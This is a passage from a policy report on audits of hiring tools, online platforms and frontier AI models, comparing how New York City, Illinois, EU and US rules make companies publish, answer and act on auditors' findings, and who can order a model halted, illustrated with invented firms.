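By this method, 70% of the ratios for which the researchers had enough data could have been below 0.8. The test is deliberately extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

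The choice of data was sometimes a worse problem. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so with enough applicants the ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Auditors can also pool data from many employers, so an employer may publish an audit based on little or none of its own hiring data.

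The law's measure for scoring tools can also hide a disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published ratio is 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews, which the audit does not report, is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

The rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of impact ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an audit may also exclude certain time periods if the summary discloses it. An employer could therefore leave out the months in which its tool performed worst, as long as it disclosed that those months were missing.

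### Checking what companies publish

Someone has to read the reports and check for missing ones. New York City has no central collection of audits, and the agency that enforces the law relied on complaints. Even at the companies it had checked, the agency found only one possible violation, while the State Comptroller's team found 17.

The agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary of the Comptroller's findings reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), and the city promised improvements.

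Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has taken a more aggressive approach across its work. More staff could check existing reports better, but they would still need a way to find employers that disclose nothing.

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. The agency would publish all the audits in one place, in a standard format that software can read. This would also preserve old results. The researchers found employers and auditors replacing one year's audit with the next at the same web address. They could find a matching 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

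Registration can't catch an employer that wrongly claims its tool is outside the law. Wright and colleagues would therefore have the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. An agency would then only have to show that an employer used such a tool, and could often learn this from the vendor's customer list.

The Illinois law avoids some of New York's problems.

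| | Illinois | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | The AI developer | The employer or employment agency |
| What becomes public | A summary and the redacted report | A summary of rates and impact ratios |
| Copy sent to officials | Yes, redacted | No |
| Overall verdict | Whether the developer has substantially complied | None required |
| Public list of who is covered | Yes, of developers that have registered | No |
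| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1,500 per violation per day |

The public list matters most because once Halden has registered as a large frontier developer, anyone can see that it owes an audit report and ask where the report is. The list will also be short, so a journalist could check every company on it in an afternoon.

### Advertising a clean audit

A company can advertise a good audit result. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard that marked every result green, although the audit had used only test data. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

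New York City law requires figures but not a verdict, so companies and auditors can supply their own. Gerchick and colleagues recommend clear public rules for how an auditor turns results into an overall judgement. A pass mark would also help, but a single cutoff would encourage companies to choose the data and method that put them just above it.

Illinois requires a verdict, but a developer could easily quote "substantially complied" in an advertisement. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework. If Halden announced that auditors had found no problems, it would probably break this rule. If it announced substantial compliance without mentioning the late tests, the case would be harder, because the Act protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

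The auditor should therefore write the summary, and the law should specify its contents. One page would be enough for the verdict, every material deviation, every recommendation, and a list of the models and questions the audit left out.

### The case against publishing

Companies have reason to fear open reports. Cooley warns that an audit can become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A company that expects publication may write less down, tell its auditor less, or send sensitive discussions through its lawyers, which would leave the public with a report based on worse evidence.

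In Illinois, publication also gives developers a reason to promise less. Halden could replace its promise to test every model before any employee uses it with a promise to test models "at appropriate times". Its next audit would look better even though its conduct had not changed. The Act offers some protection by requiring the developer to publish a material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it. Outsiders could see that the promise was weaker, but the attorney general could not punish Halden for breaking the old promise after it had been replaced.

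Confidential reports would reduce both problems, but they would make bad audits much harder to detect. Researchers found the random test scores, the missing applicants and the misleading green dashboard because the audits were public. The city's own reviewers had overlooked most of the possible violations among the companies they checked, so those problems would have stayed hidden if only the reviewers could read the reports.

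A duty to publish may also affect companies that never publish a bad result. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for its New York City jobs to comply with the law. The researchers think the law's best chance of changing the industry is to make employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. Nobody has shown that dropping the software reduced discrimination, and the people who replaced it may be more or less biased than it was.

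Working notes and interviews can stay confidential, which would let employees speak more freely, but the findings should be public. A short delay is justified only for findings that would help attackers.

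## Duties to answer and correct findings

In Illinois, a company that has to publish an audit finding does not have to act on it. European law goes further. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must carry out each audit recommendation or explain in writing why they refuse. Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must correct a system that breaks the Act's rules, even after they have sold it.

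### How Article 37 works

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each designated platform or search engine to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers much more than an Illinois audit. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that auditors check all the duties in the Act's third chapter, including risk assessment, content moderation and advertising transparency, as well as any promises the company made under official codes of conduct.

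For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. The definitions come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which the website Eurlexa reproduces:

- **Positive:** the auditor is reasonably sure that the company complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the company complied, but the auditor has remarks about the benchmarks it used or suggests improvements that would not change the conclusion.
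- **Negative:** the company did not comply.

The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them, according to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do about each recommendation. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problem. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. It may cut confidential passages from the public versions, but the Commission and the national regulator get the full text. Illinois officials get only the redacted copy.

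Under this rule, Halden, the invented AI developer, would be legally required to respond to its auditor's recommendation of a software lock. It could accept and give a date for installing the lock, or refuse and explain that a manager will check each test result by hand.

### The results so far

Almost every platform failed its first audit. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts negative overall opinions for 18 of the 19 services audited in 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 16 (84%) and treats two others as having no overall opinion. In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion, Stripchat received a positive one, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received none.

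These overall opinions make compliance look worse than it was, because a platform can fail on one duty and pass on dozens. At the level of single duties, KPMG found that negative conclusions fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The 2025 results varied widely from duty to duty:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
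| Telling people who reported illegal content what the platform decided | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Publishing figures on content moderation | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Protecting minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assessing systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

A year earlier, only 15% of conclusions on the duty in the top row were negative. Negative conclusions on recommender systems, which choose what users see, fell to zero, after reaching 25% on one duty in 2024.

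KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that audits lead to improvement. Its overall percentages also leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A platform with 90 positive and 10 negative conclusions would therefore rise from 90% to 100% positive if its next auditor reached no conclusion on those ten. Part of the improvement may come from the four services that joined in 2025, or from fear of the Commission. The figures are compatible with platforms acting on their auditors' recommendations but don't establish it.

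Not all the reports from the third round are out yet, but Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the auditor FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site. It argues that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adult users' privacy, reasoning that FTI rejected.

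### Where auditors gave no opinion

Many of the missing conclusions concern duties on which the Commission was already investigating the platform. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the accounting firm EY left out 14 provisions for Facebook in the first round. EY explained that the Commission might hold important evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte recommends this approach.

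Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 of the Digital Services Act for an auditor to withhold a conclusion because someone else may know more. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so the company had not withheld the evidence. An auditor can nearly always imagine that someone else knows more, but it could still state a conclusion based on the evidence it has.

The practice also removes the duty to respond. An auditor who reaches no conclusion makes no recommendation, so the platform has nothing to answer on the points where the Commission suspects a breach. AliExpress's first auditor gave no opinion on how the company assessed and reduced systemic risks. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failures in both, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). An audit finding in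 2024 might have led the company to act sooner, or at least to record its reasons for not acting.

### How X answered a critical audit

FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, did not follow the industry group's advice. It delivered its report on August 27, 2024, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that only this one of the 19 first-round reports contained negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI wrote that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but did not produce it.

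FTI also criticized X's policy of leaving more borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI wanted X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risk.

X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the Commission was still investigating, that the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. These reasons have some force for the borderline posts, where the Commission could reasonably take a different view, but they do not excuse X's failure to produce a document it said it had.

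X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which belongs to the industry group. BDO gave no opinion on ten provisions under investigation, including those on which FTI had given negative opinions. The next implementation report from X (2025), dated September but published in late November, has ten entries, and almost every field reads "not applicable". All ten entries concern procedures that nobody had needed during the year, such as crisis measures, and BDO had recommended nothing. The report appears to satisfy the Act, but it does not answer FTI's criticisms.

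### Whether a finding has led to a case

No public record shows that an audit finding started a Commission case. KPMG counted 15 investigations by January 2026, after 58 formal requests for information. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, eight months before the first audit report. Fabbri (2026) points out in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission keeps its files confidential, so an audit may have prompted some requests without the public knowing.

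Audit evidence did play a small part once the case against X was under way. X argued that its 2024 audit had reached a positive conclusion on its public archive of advertisements. In the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), officials replied that they need not accept an audit's outcome "at face-value". They also used the audit against X, citing the error message the auditors had received when they tried to reach the archive through an API, as the Act requires. The auditors had reached a positive conclusion despite this clear failure, so their record of the test was more useful than the conclusion itself.

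Most of the Commission's evidence came from elsewhere. Its own tests showed that X made users wait 200 seconds for a report that could arrive in 15. An outside researcher took a random sample of advertisements that users in France had seen and found only 58% of them in the archive.

In May 2026, the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million over its risk assessment. The main evidence listed in *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) includes Temu's own reports, customs data and test purchases, but no audit. KPMG had found no published audit report from Temu by December 2025.

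Since the fine, X can no longer refuse. An outside auditor will check the changes X promised, and X "will need to fully implement" any recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan*. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the plan's audit measures insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points.

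### Accident investigators who can only recommend

American transport has a much older respond-or-explain duty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It can't order changes, but when it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the aviation regulator, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. In the reply, which the public can read, the Secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and give detailed reasons for any refusal.

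The NTSB then marks each reply as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up. It has long reported that recipients accept a little over 80% of its recommendations.

This rate is high for an agency that cannot give orders, but the duty to reply cannot explain all of it. The figure includes airlines, manufacturers and state governments, which the 90-day rule does not cover, although the NTSB asks them to reply. The NTSB also decides what counts as acceptance, and it may avoid recommending things that nobody would do.

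Acceptance can also take decades. After a head-on train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB called for equipment that stops a train automatically when the driver misses a signal. Railways resisted because of the cost. Congress made the equipment compulsory only in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. A duty to reply works best when the embarrassment of refusing a change outweighs the cost of making it.

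Under Article 37, a platform hires its own auditor and can start afresh with a new one, as X did after FTI, while an airline can't replace the NTSB with friendlier investigators. The NTSB's open recommendations also stay on its public list, however many years pass.

### When a written answer changes conduct

A duty to respond can change what a company does even if there is no penalty for a bad answer. At Halden, engineers may have known about the late safety tests for months without anyone senior having to decide what to do. A one-month deadline forces somebody to decide and write down their reasons. If Halden claims that the software lock would delay every release by two weeks, the auditor can install it on one model and time the delay.

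A written refusal also proves that managers knew of the problem, which gives them a reason to choose a fix that works, even if it isn't the one the auditor proposed.

Letting companies refuse recommendations is valuable because auditors make mistakes. FTI knows less about X's systems than X does, and a recommendation that sounds sensible may cause new problems. A company that has to obey every recommendation may also press its auditor to make fewer. A respond-or-explain duty lets the company propose a better solution, as long as someone competent checks whether it is better.

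The answers become a formality when the recommendations are vague. In the first round, according to Albert, auditors advised Booking.com and Google Search to adopt clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. The auditors did not name a feature that should have had one. A company can satisfy that advice by writing a policy, without changing how it assesses risk.

Auditors also can't make useful recommendations if they let the company define its own duties. EY's contract for Facebook ruled out legal interpretation, so EY used Meta's definitions where they existed. The Act requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling users. Campaigners objected that Facebook's setting for this did not stay on, but Holznagel notes that EY did not mention the problem. Because EY had found no fault, Meta had no audit recommendation to answer on this point. Meta later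 introduced a new interface in the Netherlands because the campaign group Bits of Freedom sued.

A duty to answer in writing also won't make a company give way if it is willing to defend its refusal in public year after year, as Pornhub has been. The answer still helps a regulator by setting out exactly what the two sides disagree about, but only the regulator can settle the matter.

Some of the NTSB's methods would fit Article 37 without making recommendations binding. The Commission could grade each refusal as acceptable or unacceptable and publish the grade. The rules could also require each new auditor to report on every recommendation still open from the previous audit. Under that rule, X would have had to list FTI's criticisms again in 2025, next to BDO's comment on each. The Commission would need more staff time, but reading refusals is much less work than investigating a platform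 from scratch.

### Losing a certificate under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a finding by an outside assessor, called a notified body, can keep a product off the market. Portcrest, the invented maker of face-recognition cameras, will need a certificate from a notified body once the rules apply in December 2027.

The assessor examines Portcrest's technical documents and quality management system. It can ask for more evidence, run its own tests and look at the training data. If those aren't enough, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the cameras fail the assessment, the assessor must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons, and Portcrest can't lawfully sell them in the EU. If the fault lies in the training data, Portcrest has to retrain the system before it applies again.

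A certificate for a system like Portcrest's lasts up to four years, and the assessor can renew it after a new assessment. While the certificate is valid, the assessor audits Portcrest periodically and may test the cameras again. Portcrest must report planned changes that could affect compliance so the assessor can decide whether the changes require a new assessment.

Suppose a test in the second year shows that a software update has made the cameras wrongly pick out darker-skinned fans far more often than others. The assessor sets a deadline, perhaps 30 days. If Portcrest fixes the fault in time, it keeps the certificate. Otherwise the assessor must restrict, suspend or withdraw it, depending on how serious the fault is. A restriction might exclude large stadiums, where the errors would affect the most people. Portcrest can appeal.

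The assessor has to tell the national authority that approved it about any refusal, restriction, suspension or withdrawal. It must also tell other assessors, which makes it harder for Portcrest to take the same cameras to a more lenient assessor. X faced no similar obstacle when it changed auditors.

### Systems already on the market

Withdrawing a certificate does not by itself switch off the cameras that Portcrest has already sold. That depends on Article 20 of the AI Act, under which a provider must act immediately once it has reason to think that its system breaks the rules. Losing the certificate would be a very strong reason. If Portcrest has 60 cameras with dealers and 200 in stadiums, it can choose among these measures, as long as its choice deals with the fault:

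| Measure | What Portcrest would do |
|---|---|
| Bring the system into line | Send all 260 cameras a software update that removes the fault |
| Withdraw it | Stop dealers from selling the 60 cameras they hold |
| Disable it | Switch off face recognition in the 200 cameras in stadiums |
| Recall it | Take those 200 cameras back or out of service |

Portcrest must tell its dealers and, where relevant, the stadiums. If the fault also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Portcrest must investigate the cause at once and inform the authorities and the assessor. Explaining in writing why it prefers to leave the cameras running would not be enough.

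This duty is much stronger than the one in Article 37, but it depends on somebody finding the fault. Most makers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so they have no outside certificate to lose. Corvane, the fictional maker of a hiring tool, must also correct the tool if it breaks the rules, but Corvane itself judges whether the tool breaks them unless an authority or a customer intervenes.

Outsiders may have trouble supplying the missing evidence. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, criticize the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no right to data, unlike the Digital Services Act. A fan wrongly excluded by Portcrest's cameras could complain but would not know how often this happens to others.

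Makers also choose and pay their notified bodies, so an assessor that withdraws a certificate may lose a client. It may also hesitate because withdrawal is so severe. The power to set a deadline or restrict a certificate helps because it gives the assessor an option between ignoring a moderate fault and taking the product off the market.

### External evaluations under the EU code of practice

General-purpose models don't need these certificates. Companies with the most capable models can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by following a voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks such as help with weapons or loss of human control. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

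After an external evaluation, a signatory must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, a report on the model that includes any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. It must also justify its decision to go ahead with the model and state whether input from outsiders informed that decision.

The code also lets a signatory proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it set beforehand. Otherwise it must first reduce the risks, which can mean adding safeguards, restricting access, or delaying or withdrawing the model.

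Suppose Halden has signed the code, and its model again scores 31 in Halden's own cyberattack test but 46 in an outside evaluator's, above the limit of 40. Halden would have to send the AI Office the evaluator's report, if one is available, and could not release the model based on its own score alone. It might add safeguards and test again, or argue that the evaluator allowed an unrealistic number of attempts. The AI Office could compare that argument with the evaluator's evidence.

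The code requires less of companies when a recommendation doesn't affect whether the risk is acceptable. If the evaluator advises Halden to repeat the test after every update, Halden doesn't have to accept the advice or give reasons for rejecting it. It only has to describe in general terms how it reached its decision. The public may see even less, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Adding the Article 37 duty would be a small change. Each evaluator could list its recommendations at the end of its report, and the company would send the AI Office a reply to each one within a month.

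## Who should be able to order a fix or a halt

A company that must answer every audit recommendation can still refuse them all. When it disagrees with its auditor about a model that may be dangerous, the law has to give the final decision to the auditor, a regulator or the company itself.

Suppose Halden, the invented AI developer, has also promised in its framework to test every model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor discovers that Halden released a model without running this test. Nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous. If the auditor's finding binds Halden directly, Halden has to withdraw the model until it passes. If the finding goes to a regulator, officials can order Halden to withdraw the model, restrict it or run the test. If Halden decides, the model may stay on sale untested.

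### The case for binding findings

When safety findings are not binding, known dangers can go unfixed. X refused to act on its auditor's criticisms of its risk assessment, and American railways took half a century to install the automatic brakes that accident investigators had called for. Delay could do more damage with an AI model because the model may gain users every day. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can take back the copies.

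Companies also have a financial reason to wait longer than the public would want. Suppose that withdrawing the model for 30 days would cost Halden $150 million in sales. If the model is dangerous, there is a 4% chance that someone uses it during those 30 days in an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The average damage is then $2 billion. But Halden can't lose more than the $10 billion it is worth, so its own average loss is at most $400 million. If it looks only at its finances, it should withdraw the model when it thinks the model is more than 37.5% likely to be dangerous (150 ÷ 400). Someone who counted the full damage would withdraw it on much weaker evidence.

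An automatic consequence is also predictable. If Halden knows that a missing test means immediate withdrawal, it has a strong reason to run the test, because it can't hope that an official will overlook the omission.

### The case against

If auditors' findings are binding, developers must obey the mistaken ones too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are "notoriously difficult to construct". Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of safe models. If auditors run it on 100 safe models a year and every flagged model must be withdrawn, developers will have to withdraw about five safe models a year. This objection is weaker for findings of plain fact, such as whether a test result exists, because an auditor is unlikely to be wrong about those, whereas it can easily be wrong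 about what a terrorist could do with a model.

A private firm that can stop a product also holds a power that normally belongs to the state. American courts have long been wary of this. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set working hours and wages for the whole industry. But private bodies may help an agency that keeps the final decision. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private company helps run, because the Federal Communications Commission remains in charge.

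The closest case to an AI auditor's halt order is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). In a preliminary ruling, a federal appeals court barred FINRA, a private body that supervises American brokers, from expelling a brokerage until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The ruling suggests that a federal law letting AI auditors shut down a product would be more likely to survive a court challenge if a public agency had to confirm the order first. States have their own rules on delegating power to private bodies. European law is more permissive about private power of this kind, and its notified bodies can already refuse or withdraw certificates.

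Requiring an auditor's approval for every release would also cause delays. There are few qualified auditors, and a queue would hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones. The delay could make products less safe, for example if Halden fixed a security flaw but had to wait three weeks for approval to release the fix. A law could avoid this by letting companies release urgent fixes first and have them checked afterwards.

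The most serious objection is that auditors may soften findings that would have drastic consequences. Reporting three late tests would have cost Halden's auditor $600,000 on average in lost business. If an adverse finding took Halden's main product off the market, the chance of losing the $2 million contract might rise by 80 percentage points instead of 30, and reporting it would cost the auditor $1.6 million on average. In Gujarat, where serious pollution could lead the regulator to close a plant, auditors hired by the plants hid most of the dust and soot violations. Lawmakers should therefore not make findings binding while the company still chooses its auditor.

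### How much evidence a halt needs

Whoever makes the decision has to weigh the cost of a wrongful halt against the cost of a missed danger. Suppose that a 30-day halt of the untested model costs Halden and its customers $200 million altogether. If the model is safe, the halt wastes all of this. If the model is dangerous, the halt prevents an average of $2 billion in damage, so failing to halt it leaves society $1.8 billion worse off. The chance of danger at which a halt becomes worthwhile is:

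cost of a wrongful halt ÷ (cost of a wrongful halt + cost of a missed danger) = 200 ÷ (200 + 1,800) = 10%

This is far below the standard in an ordinary American civil case, where the claim has to be more likely true than not.

The regulator may have the cheaper option of ordering Halden to block detailed answers about biology, which would cost $10 million. Determined users would get around the block half the time, so it would prevent an average of $1 billion in damage if the model is dangerous. The table gives the average net benefit of each order in millions of dollars.

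| Chance that the model is dangerous | Block biology answers | Halt the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | −7 | −194 |
| 3% | +20 | −140 |
| 36% | +350 | +520 |

Blocking is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. A halt would be worthwhile above 10% if it were the only option, but when a block is available, a halt is the better order only above 19%, because the block already removes half of the danger at a twentieth of the cost. A regulator that can only order a full halt will therefore either halt when a block would be better or wait when a block is already worthwhile.

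The result of the missing test can move the model to a different row. Suppose experts estimate a 3% chance that the model is dangerous before the test, and the test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If the model fails, the chance rises to about 36%, and the regulator should halt it. If it passes, the chance falls to about 0.3%, and even blocking its biology answers is no longer justified. The regulator should therefore first order a block on the biology answers and an immediate test.

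These results depend on guesses about a kind of attack with hardly any record. If the chance of an attack during the month were 0.4% instead of 4%, a halt would prevent only $200 million of damage and, even if the regulator were certain that the model was dangerous, would barely break even. Financial averages also count deaths like any other loss, and many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid an irreversible disaster.

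But the calculation does show a problem with laws that demand proof of danger before any order. The evidence is missing because Halden didn't run the test. If officials need proof to act, a developer that suspects a bad result is better off not testing. A company that skips a promised test should have to show that its model is safe enough to stay on sale.

### Grades of severity in nursing homes

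For decades, state inspectors have given each fault in an American nursing home a letter from A to L, based on how serious it is and how much of the home it affects.

| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could cause minimal harm at most | A | B | C |
| Could cause more than minimal harm | D | E | F |
| Has caused actual harm | G | H | I |
| Immediate jeopardy to residents' health or safety | J | K | L |

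A home with no fault graded worse than C is still in substantial compliance, though it must file a plan of correction for a B or a C. For a D or worse, the government can impose sanctions such as outside monitoring, compulsory staff training, fines or a refusal to pay for new residents. Sanctions depend on scope as well as severity. An isolated fault that could harm someone may lead only to monitoring or a prescribed plan, but if the same fault is widespread, the rules call for a sanction from a heavier group.

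Fixed deadlines limit how long officials can delay. If a home with a fault graded D to I hasn't returned to substantial compliance after three months, the government must stop paying for new residents. After six months, it must end the home's participation in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs on which most homes depend. For immediate jeopardy, it must end participation within 23 days of the end of the inspection, unless a temporary manager takes over to remove the danger. The state agency that inspects a home usually recommends the sanctions, and a federal or state official imposes them.

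Grading doesn't remove the temptation to go easy on a nursing home. Federal inspectors repeated some of the states' inspections between 2002 and 2007, and GAO reported that about 15% of those state inspections had missed at least one fault in the two most serious categories, even though the state inspectors were public employees who didn't depend on the homes for business. GAO also found that some homes corrected their faults just in time to avoid a sanction and then let them recur. A graded system for AI would need repeat inspections and heavier consequences for repeated faults.

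Halden's missing test would probably rate an F. The model is not known to have harmed anyone, but it could, and it is available to every customer. A three-month deadline is much too long for a product that a million people might start using in a week. An AI scheme needs a separate grade for faults whose danger nobody has measured, with a deadline of days for measuring it.

### The financial auditor's duty to escalate

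An auditor can have a duty to raise the alarm without having any power to give orders. Under Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who comes across a possible illegal act at a listed company has to take these steps:

1. Work out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the accounts.
2. Tell the appropriate managers and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
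3. Report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers have not dealt with it properly, and this failure is likely to lead the auditor to qualify its opinion or resign.

The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns. Private parties can't sue the auditor over the report's conclusions.

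Auditors rarely go this far. The SEC received about 30 of these reports in roughly the first seven years of the rule, according to GAO. Boards may usually act before the last step, or auditors may avoid reaching the conclusion that would trigger it. The public can't tell which, because most of the process happens inside the company.

The same escalation steps would suit Halden. The auditor would tell the head of safety about the missing test on Monday, and the board on Wednesday if nothing had happened. By Friday, either the board or the auditor would have told the regulator. Halden would have a chance to fix the problem first, but couldn't hide it from the regulator.

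Anthropic has proposed something similar to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays a Politico report on the company's confidential draft bill, which would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator who found something alarming in the first week of a three-month assessment could therefore wait until the end to report it. The 72 hours should instead start when the evaluator has good reason to believe the danger exists.

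### One missing test under four systems

Suppose Halden released the untested model on March 1, 2028. The auditor discovers the missing test on June 1 and delivers the full report on July 1.

In Illinois, Halden has to publish a redacted report by July 31. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for the broken promise, but the audit rules don't require Halden to run the test or restrict the model, though publicity may persuade it to.

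Under a respond-or-explain rule, Halden has a month to answer if the auditor recommends running the test at once. It could agree, or reply that an earlier model with similar training passed. That might be a reasonable argument if the two models are alike, but nobody can overrule Halden if they aren't, and the newer model stays on sale in the meantime.

European certificates don't cover general-purpose models. If they did, Halden would have to show an outside assessor its test result before March 1, so the missing test would stop the release. If Halden skipped the test on a later update, the assessor would set a deadline and could then suspend the certificate. The drawback is that every model would have to wait for an assessor, including the many that would pass.

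Under a graded system, the auditor classifies the fault as serious, with the danger unknown, and has to notify the regulator by June 2. The regulator orders Halden to block detailed biology answers immediately and to run the test within ten days, with the auditor watching. If the model passes, the regulator lifts the block and Halden files a plan to prevent another missed test. If it fails, the regulator halts the model.

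| System | Who decides what happens to the model | Earliest limit imposed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Halden | None under the audit rules |
| Respond-or-explain | Halden | None |
| Certificate | The assessor | Before release on March 1 |
| Graded | The regulator | June 2 |

The graded system responds in proportion to the danger, but only the certificate system protects anyone between March and June. A law could add that protection to the graded system by requiring an auditor to confirm, before release, that the few tests concerning catastrophic risks took place and that each score is under the developer's limit. This would take hours rather than months, because the auditor would be checking a record and not judging the whole model. Everything that needs more judgement could go to the regulator under the graded rules.

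### The proposals of late 2026

Congress is considering three bills that would let the federal government stop a model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Governor Gavin Newsom released a separate set of recommendations for California in November.

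| Proposal | Who tests the model | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal or public use | The Commerce Secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency halting orders |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff's bill | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
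| Revised FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan's bill | Independent verification organizations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| California's recommendations | Independent testers, at every stage from training to deployment | The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |

The MONITOR Act differs from the other two federal bills in what happens when the regulator does nothing. An understaffed agency delays safe products under a licensing system, where a model can't be sold without approval, but lets dangerous ones through under a blocking power, where a model goes on sale unless somebody stops it. Halden's untested model would be unlikely to get past a licensing agency that asked for the test result. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator could discover that the test was missing, but with no federal standard requiring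 it, officials would have to argue from the possible danger alone.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem of private power, because public employees would do the testing and a public official would make the decision. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The sponsors released the draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would let the Commerce Department's AI center limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

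The emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary might be able to halt a model but lack the routine testing that would show which one to halt. Voluntary audits could fill some of the gap. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

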